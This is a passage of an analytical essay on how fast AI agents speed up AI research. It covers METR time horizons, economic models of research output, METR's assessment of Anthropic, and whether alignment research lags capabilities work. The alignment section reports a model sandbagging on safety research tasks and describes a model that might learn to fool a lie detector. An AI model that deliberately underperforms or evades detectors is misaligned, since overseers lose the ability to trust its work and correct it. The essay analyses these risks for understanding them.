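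Monitoring is often repetitive, while the parts of a serving system have to work together. Automatic tests can catch many faults in serving code, so the gap in success between the two kinds of task should be much smaller if only ease of checking mattered. The size of the gap is fairly good evidence that predictability matters too. However, the comparison is imperfect because monitoring tasks may be shorter and false alarms are also easy to recognize.

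### Task length

Long tasks tend to have more parts that depend on one another and slower feedback, so length might explain much of what people attribute to the other properties. METR's time horizon is the standard way to measure its effect. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

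p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* equals one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. With a curve of that shape, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and about 35% of 20-hour tasks.

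A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times reflect people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task in METR's suite is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. By early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update covers models, such as GPT-6 Astra, that can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which works out to about a tenfold increase each year.

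This growth counts against the idea that agents need work they can divide up. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Such a task is hard to split up and the steps are hard to predict, but a program can still check the result.

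According to OpenAI's figures on daily research, agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was thus 11 percentage points lower when tasks were twice as long, while the gap between monitoring and serving code was 54 points.

The figures also don't fit a simple model in which every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. Under that model, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to about 21%. In March, the success rates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where squaring would have predicted 5%. Agents may catch some of their own mistakes, or researchers may delegate only the long tasks that suit agents. Failures may also cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of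 METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. These tasks were similar in length, so something else must account for the difference.

### Why newer models are harder to measure

A test can measure a model's time horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) already had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement could barely distinguish it from a model several times better or worse. From May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks.

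The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did for the November update. But timing people on a week-long task costs far more than timing them on an afternoon's work, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The update also includes open-ended tasks that need judgment, but these require human graders and are too few to show how fast models are improving.

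In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in the human completion times could matter. METR's analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact and ignores failed attempts. Accounting for those failures raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

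The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor also lengthens all the horizons by that factor, which doesn't change their growth rate. The trend could still be biased if stronger people worked on the harder tasks. METR's times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have been growing faster than it estimates.

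*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's method makes steady growth almost inevitable. METR mainly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and because it fits a logistic curve, a model that solves one more long task will land close to the trend line. This is a good reason to be cautious about small changes in the trend, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole rise from 50 minutes to a work week, which required models to solve more than one extra task.

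### Messy tasks and human graders

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. The study tested models from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap it measured is out of date. METR's later work separates the difficulty of doing a messy task from the difficulty of grading it.

In one follow-up, METR found that agents' results looked substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. METR's list of *Notes* includes a similar result from March 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. About half of the recent agents' changes that passed the tests weren't good enough for the software's maintainers to merge. At that rate, if an agent passes 70% of the tests, only about 35% of its changes would be usable.

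Some of the apparent advantage of checkable work may therefore come from a lower standard. In the shadow evaluations, authors graded papers on whether they were worth publishing, while a test suite may not check whether code is readable or fits the rest of the program. A fair comparison would have people grade both kinds of work as a whole. The advantage would probably shrink, but it would remain where the score measures exactly what people want, such as the running time of a correct program.

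Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks, and models do much worse there. Naam found that time horizons were more than 100 times longer on benchmarks than on internal work, though this gap partly reflects differences between models. When he uses benchmark estimates for each company's own models, they are still 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

METR's new judgment tasks test unscored work more directly. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which matters for conceptual alignment research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who helped run the shadow evaluations, was not surprised that models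 fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the move toward more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Still, models are improving at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task a year ago, and that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". Models can therefore improve at work that a program can't grade. The tasks are too few and the ratings too coarse to show whether models are improving more slowly at this work than at coding or merely started from a lower level.

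### Mathematics as a test of insight

If agents fail at invention because they can't have new ideas, they should also fail at famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where experts have usually exhausted the routine approaches over decades. But people can check a proof, and so can a program if the proof is in a suitable formal language.

One such problem concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* variables that can each be true or false. The solver is given a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must determine whether any choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. Researchers knew faster methods, but under the exponential time hypothesis, any method would still need at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables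 would double that minimum.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October. The exponent in the algorithm's running time, o(n), becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as the puzzle grows, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn), however small *c* is. It also counts all the solutions, which is harder than determining whether one exists.

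An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (pieces of text) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. According to the publication page, people understand only "some parts" of the work, so the Lean check gave them grounds to accept the result before they fully understood it. At about the same time, OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had independently found a proof of a similar result.

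An August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, shows how checking can help before there is a proof. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician gave the problem to an unreleased Claude model, which tried 650 ideas without success. When he asked again, the model coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. Anthropic reports that the subagents reviewed one another's work and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Such checks can't prove a general claim, but a single failure can rule out a false one within seconds. The search produced a new lower bound, which is a partial result rather than a proof of the hypothesis.

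People were more involved in another case. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had solved a "Holy Grail" problem with Claude's help (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

The 3-SAT result shows that a task can require insight and still be automated. It also suggests that agents don't always need a predictable path or a task that splits into routine parts. It doesn't show how reliably models produce such insights, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the failures.

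The result also makes the failure on InnovationEval more puzzling. Both tasks had a clear goal, a reliable check and no known route to a solution, yet a model solved one and agents made little progress on the other. One likely reason is the difference in how fast and consistent the feedback is. A model can test a step in a proof by reasoning about it or running a short calculation, whereas testing a new training method takes hours of processor time and may give a different score on the next run.

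Another reason is that mathematicians can check a proof in pieces. Once a model has proved an intermediate result, that result stays true and the model can build on it. The agent in the earlier example, which gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time, completes about 36% of its attempts. If it can check each step and retry once after an error, and the second try is independent of the first, it completes about 98%. Experiments rarely give such firm intermediate results. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, and the next experiment will then rest on a false conclusion.

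Ease of checking and predictability aren't fully separate explanations of success, because checking each step prevents errors from accumulating. Unpredictability does less harm when an agent can quickly tell that it has gone wrong.

### Differences in models, budgets and training

The mathematical results came from internal research models, while the shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the difference in outcome may be due to the models. The models in several rows of the table are at least one generation apart. A small trial in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) indicates how much a change of model can matter. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast, needing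 about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

Budgets also vary. Each agent in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 of model credits for six days, whereas some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). More money wouldn't necessarily have rescued the two papers, since neither Opus 4.8 agent spent even half of its credits. A scaffold that kept restarting the search might have helped more. In the August mathematics search, the useful work began only after a person told the model to try again.

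Differences in training are the hardest to remove. An easy check can help an agent during a task, or help developers train the model beforehand. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because programs can grade the answers. A model might therefore do well at mathematics mainly because developers trained it on so much mathematics, even if nothing checks its answers while it works.

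If training matters most, developers could build graded exercises for a new field, and the resulting skill might carry over to that field's unscored questions. If the check has to be present during the work, progress on unscored research will be slower. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.0 did about half as well without the score, but that drop could have been due to chance.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, attributes much of the recent speed of progress to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The pace was about tenfold a year at the time of the analysis, and the doubling time in METR's November update implies the same pace, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

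### What would count against ease of checking

The most informative experiment would give one model, with one scaffold and one budget, two sets of tasks that take people equally long. The first set would have predictable steps but no score the agent could see, such as classifying false answers in transcripts as lies or honest errors. Experts would grade these results afterward against evidence hidden from the agent. The second set would have an instant, reliable score but no known approach. If the agent did better on the first set, predictable steps would be a better predictor of success than a visible score.

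OpenAI could run a rough version of this test on its existing records by comparing success rates for monitoring and serving code among tasks of the same length. A large remaining gap would weaken the case for checking as a predictor of success, particularly if people had graded both kinds of work to the same standard.

The claim that ease of checking predicts success would also lose support if the models that solve open mathematical problems kept failing to invent training methods, even when they could run thousands of cheap experiments. Something specific to empirical research would then be holding them back. Rapid progress on METR's judgment tasks would also be evidence against this claim. If models soon designed evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, without training on a score for evaluation design or a close substitute, the lack of an automatic check would have been a smaller obstacle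 than it now appears.

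## From automated tasks to faster progress

A laboratory can automate most of its tasks and still speed up only modestly, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *S* is the speedup of the whole, *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 19, with 9 for the faster part and 10 for the rest, which is a speedup of about 5.3. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 10.

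Beyond a certain point, a laboratory gains more by automating new tasks than by speeding up those already automated. Making the automated 90% of the work a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speedup to only 9.2, while halving the share that only people can do would double the maximum speedup to 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects together: better technology gets more research out of each processor and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in the model are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another, so the first effect adds less and less without the second.

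Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about 26% of the company's AI R&D. This figure can't be used as *p*, the share of work that AI speeds up, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead.

### When people do more of what has become cheap

Researchers can change the mix of work in a project when AI speeds up some tasks, whereas Amdahl's law assumes the mix stays the same. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's researchers told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Someone who can test ten versions in an afternoon has less need to work out in advance which is best.

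Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this idea to estimate how much more research Anthropic gets from merging eight times as much code per engineer. His first model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

Y = q₁^β × q₂^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *q₁* is the amount of code, *q₂* is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI helps only with code. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Under Amdahl's law, coding eight times faster would give only 1.8 times as much research.

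The two results differ because the formulas are based on different assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Higher values mean the inputs can replace each other more easily, and the Cobb-Douglas formula corresponds to a σ of 1. Kwa calculated what several values of σ would imply, given that code output has risen eightfold.

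| σ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will move their hours elsewhere, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speedup in coding, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a modest speedup is enough. The model rules out a σ of exactly 0, because code output could then at most double before the rest of the work limited it.

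However, the model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. A skeptic could argue instead that if thinking is the limit, much of the new code must be unnecessary. Kwa takes this possibility seriously because he sees colleagues generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6).

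Dividing by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times the code. One version of Kwa's model, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, gives 2.3 to 2.7 times the research before this correction and 1.8 to 2.1 times after it. But longer code probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

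If AI also sped up all the work other than coding by a factor of 1.3, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### Computing power as a second input

Researchers also need processors to test their ideas, so 2.5 times the research labor doesn't mean 2.5 times the progress. A simple model gives the two inputs equal weight:

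pace of progress ∝ √(L × C)

*L* is effective labor, which includes the help people get from AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If *C* stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times the labor, and ten times the labor raises the pace only 3.2 times. Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's slightly different weights, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, under which doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labor. This may be why Anthropic could report in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace, even if its researchers were already getting more than twice as much done.

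Computing power is also growing, and Kwa says it triples every year. Under Greenblatt's weights, that would multiply the research input by about 1.6 annually. But compute was already growing before AI helped with research. For years, growth in inputs mostly kept progress at a steady pace, because new ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones.

The square-root formula assumes that labor can always make up for missing experiments at the same rate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this assumption using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of its model give opposite answers. In one, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so enough AI labor could keep raising the pace without more processors. In the other, σ is about 0, and extra labor achieves almost nothing unless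 compute grows too.

How much automation speeds up progress depends heavily on how large an experiment has to be before researchers can learn from it. If small models are informative, a cluster of fixed size can run more useful experiments each year as training becomes more efficient. If ideas have to be tested at close to frontier scale, the cluster can run only a few experiments, no matter how many ideas agents propose. Some results from small models hold at scale, as the speedrun's Muon optimizer did, but some training methods work only at large scale.

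Labor can also make the use of compute more efficient, as with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel and the five-minute pilots in Foster and colleagues' tests. But AlphaEvolve's kernel shortened Gemini's training by only about 1%, and if the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model is right, making full use of ten times the labor would take about ten times the compute.

Compute for experiments is only one possible limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds data, processors for running the agents, and processors for the final training run. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

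### METR's measurement at Anthropic

These models predict the pace of progress from its inputs. In its November assessment, METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models had been improving. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

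METR saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither asked to try the models nor was given the chance. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic could decline requests, and that the evidence it redacted includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check.

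Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

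Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change in pace. METR's data on newer, unreleased models are evidence against that view. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A November 2026 entry in the pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work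 through problems before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have had the same speedup a year later.

This is a serious rival explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents all day, so if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's pace should have risen a second time. According to nostalgebraist, each company has sped up only once.

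METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It has also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But it guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this figure. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders therefore have much better grounds for believing that progress in Anthropic's models has accelerated than that AI is the main cause.

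METR reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

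The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed so far.

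### What well-specified tasks leave out

An index like AECI combines scores from tasks with clear answers, which make up a good deal of AI R&D. It is good evidence that models are getting better at such tasks faster than before, but much weaker evidence about their ability to choose a research question or judge an odd result. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's public index, but they scored 17 points apart on tasks taken from Epoch staff's own work.

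Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing AI R&D benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most economically valuable work needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. For example, a model that is good at tuning training code could help produce a successor that is even better at it but just as poor at deciding what to train. Under Amdahl's law, the work that had not sped up would then limit overall progress. An index of well-specified tasks might not show this problem until the index itself began to rise more slowly.

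METR's estimate could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it would not reflect progress on work that nobody can score, even if models are improving just as fast there.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be for AI to have doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

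Cotra first separates software from hardware. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms use that compute more efficiently. Suppose each source used to supply one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four while compute still supplies one, software must supply three, or three times as much as before. If software used to supply two-thirds of the original progress, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

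She then applies the square-root model. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labor has to rise 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3).

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. At the old pace, hiring and growth in compute roughly made up for this. At twice the pace, the easy ideas run out sooner, but hiring hasn't sped up to match, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months would be perhaps 10, but calls the figure very uncertain. She means that each researcher would experience ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams lose time to coordination.

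The first two steps are very sensitive to the measured pace. The table repeats them for several speedups, before any allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall speedup due to AI | Labor uplift if software was half of past progress | Labor uplift if software was two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 3.2x | 2.6x |
| 1.8x | 6.8x | 4.8x |
| 2x | 9x | 6.3x |
| 3x | 25x | 16x |

The 1.4 in the top row is METR's estimate with all developers included, and the table credits all of that acceleration to AI. The 1.8 is based on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling. METR considers both 1.4 and 3 possible, and they imply labor uplifts that differ by a factor of about six to eight.

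Squaring the speedup to get the labor required is also an assumption. With Greenblatt's weights, a software speedup of 2 to 3 needs 3.5 to 7.4 times the labor instead of 4 to 9. If labor replaces experiments more easily than that, the uplift could be smaller still. If Whitfill and Wu's other model is right, no amount of extra labor would have doubled the pace, so something else must have, possibly more compute for experiments. METR has publicly reported that *training* compute did not grow faster, but Cotra's second step depends on compute for experiments.

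Cotra notes that her result is close to what Anthropic's staff report, an average uplift of about 12 in October. But that number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. It also probably measures speed more than value. In METR's spring survey, the typical gain in value was about half to two-thirds of the gain in speed. At that ratio, an uplift of 12 in speed would be roughly 6 to 8 in value, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9, though both estimates are rough and could agree by chance.

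Running Cotra's steps forward from Kwa's estimate provides another check. A labor uplift of 2.5 would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.6 and overall progress by only 1.3 to 1.4. That is near the bottom of METR's range and close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. Kwa's figure is for the spring and counts only help with code. For both estimates to be right, the uplift must have grown about fourfold by October, AI must help a great deal with work other than coding, or both must be partly true.

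### Progress without research taste

Anthropic argues that AI could keep accelerating research even if it never learned to choose good questions. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude does this kind of work well. If people focus on setting directions, which is a few percent of the work, and leave the rest to Claude, each person can steer far more research than before.

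The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports this, since most of its speedup came from shallow or moderate ideas. But contestants mostly used methods that others had already published, and a field that produced only small improvements would eventually have fewer such methods to draw on.

A more basic difficulty is that the speedup can't keep compounding while people still set the research directions. Suppose that setting directions took 5% of researchers' time before AI. By Amdahl's law, automating everything else could make their labor up to 20 times as productive, and with fixed compute for experiments, the pace of software progress could rise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. That would be an enormous change, and it requires no taste from AI. But each new model speeds up work on the next only until progress reaches that ceiling, where the people setting directions are the limit. After that, a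 faster model adds almost nothing unless it also takes over some of their choices.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this limit has begun to matter. The company says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and poor choices waste compute as well as time. Anthropic also writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once. If so, a shortage of compute may hold back progress before a lack of taste does.

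Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising although the number of people and processors stays the same:

a + b × c > 1

The term *a* is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms, by itself, changes how much further improvement researchers make each year. It is usually well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The other two terms describe the help from AI, where *b* is how much a model's capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and *c* is how much those capabilities speed up the search for better algorithms. Bottlenecks in labor, compute or data all lower *c*. A laboratory can therefore double its pace and still not meet the condition, if its pace then stays at the new level.

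In a rough calibration from September, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Uplift reported by engineers suggests a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 4, while a 9% gain would multiply it by about 2.4. The researchers stress how uncertain both percentages are, and say that the gain per point has been rising lately.

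The rise can continue only if AI keeps taking over work that people now do. AI doesn't need a great researcher's taste for that, since agents that merely discard bad experiments early would save attention and compute. The best model in *TasteVal* already chose experiments more efficiently than the experts, but only on fixed problems that could be scored quickly. Most of the choices that Anthropic's staff still make are of other kinds.

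## Forecasting alignment research against capabilities research

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate covers only capabilities. Alignment research may not have sped up as much. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety could be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Agents speed up both kinds of research at once. If capabilities research becomes six times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, a laboratory will reach any given level of capability having done half as much alignment work as it would have done without AI.

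### The case for a lag

A larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research has no score to measure progress by. In March, Africa wrote that his team had not yet found a precise question to work on in three of its five research agendas. Agents can't run experiments to answer a question until someone has stated it. Capabilities teams have this problem less often because they can nearly always aim for a lower cost or a higher test score.

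Researchers are also less likely to notice errors in alignment research than in capabilities research. If a capabilities team chooses a poor mix of training data, the next model predicts text worse than expected, and someone looks for the cause. But suppose an alignment team trains a model until a lie detector stops catching it. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie in ways the detector misses, and the team's graphs look the same in both cases.

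The agents doing the research could add to this problem by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than they could. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. If models sandbag on safety work but not on capabilities work, alignment research will fall behind even where the two need the same skills. One reported case doesn't show how common sandbagging is.

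Finally, people have to trust alignment results before they can test them on stronger systems, whereas a capabilities team can train a larger model and see whether its method still works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Someone with that view can accept every good result on today's models and still doubt that the same methods will be enough for later ones.

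### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

Much alignment work is ordinary machine-learning engineering. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what they are aiming for. It needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects the same agents to do both. He concludes that speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research isn't a priority, since it will happen anyway.

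Direct alignment work makes a particular model behave better, for instance by checking its training data for examples that reward cheating or supervising the model while it trains. Cotton-Barratt compares this work to engineering, and empirical research to science. Some direct work is a huge amount of careful reading, which agents can divide among themselves.

But he groups benchmark design with conceptual research because both lack a clear signal of progress, even though designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of an empirical project. His argument therefore shows that part of alignment research should keep pace with capabilities research, but it gives less indication of how large that part is.

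Alignment research may also need less computing power than capabilities research. In a typical search by Chen and colleagues, training all the methods took only about 75 processor-hours in total. A capabilities team can use far more than that on one experiment. Africa reports that Anthropic favors research in which ten experiments on weak models replace one expensive experiment on a strong model. If alignment teams can learn what they need that way, a shortage of processors will slow them less, and extra labor from agents will help them more. The saving disappears if the behavior they want to study appears only in the strongest models.

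Capabilities research also has unscored parts, such as deciding which line of work deserves a year of effort or whether a gain on a small model will hold on a large one. A laboratory may have to commit millions of dollars to a training run before it knows whether the gain will hold, so capabilities researchers also have to trust some results before they can test them. But when they are wrong, the failed run makes the mistake obvious.

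Agents may also get better at unscored work faster than people expect. Africa tentatively estimated in March that well-specified mathematics and theory would be automated 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning. Seven months later, a Claude model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. That result is a reason to distrust confident claims about which kind of work will be automated last, though unlike the proof, an argument about what deceptive alignment is can't be checked by a program.

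### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented inputs shows how these arguments combine. Suppose AI makes scored work 20 times as fast, partly scored work 4 times as fast and unscored work 1.2 times as fast. Suppose also that before AI, capabilities researchers spent 70% of their time on scored work, 20% on partly scored work and 10% on unscored work, while alignment researchers spent 40%, 25% and 35%.

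Amdahl's law extends easily to three kinds of work. Each share of the old working time shrinks by its own speedup, and the total speedup is 1 divided by the time that remains:

Capabilities: 1 / (0.70/20 + 0.20/4 + 0.10/1.2) = 5.9

Alignment: 1 / (0.40/20 + 0.25/4 + 0.35/1.2) = 2.7

The speedups for each kind of work are the same in both lines, so the whole gap between 5.9 and 2.7 comes from how the researchers divided their time. Unscored work now takes about half of the capabilities researchers' remaining time and 78% of the alignment researchers'. Better coding agents would therefore hardly help the alignment team, whose speedup would rise only from 2.7 to 2.8 even if scored work took no time.

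Now suppose AI gets better at unscored work and makes it 3 times as fast instead of 1.2, with everything else unchanged. The capabilities figure rises to 8.5 and the alignment figure to 5.0. Alignment research gains 88% and capabilities research 42%, because alignment research includes more unscored work.

These figures describe labor, but progress also depends on experiments. Under the rule Cotra uses, capabilities progress grows with labor to the power of 0.5 when computing is fixed. If alignment research depends more on labor and less on computing, its progress might grow with labor to the power of 0.8, for example.

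| | Capabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
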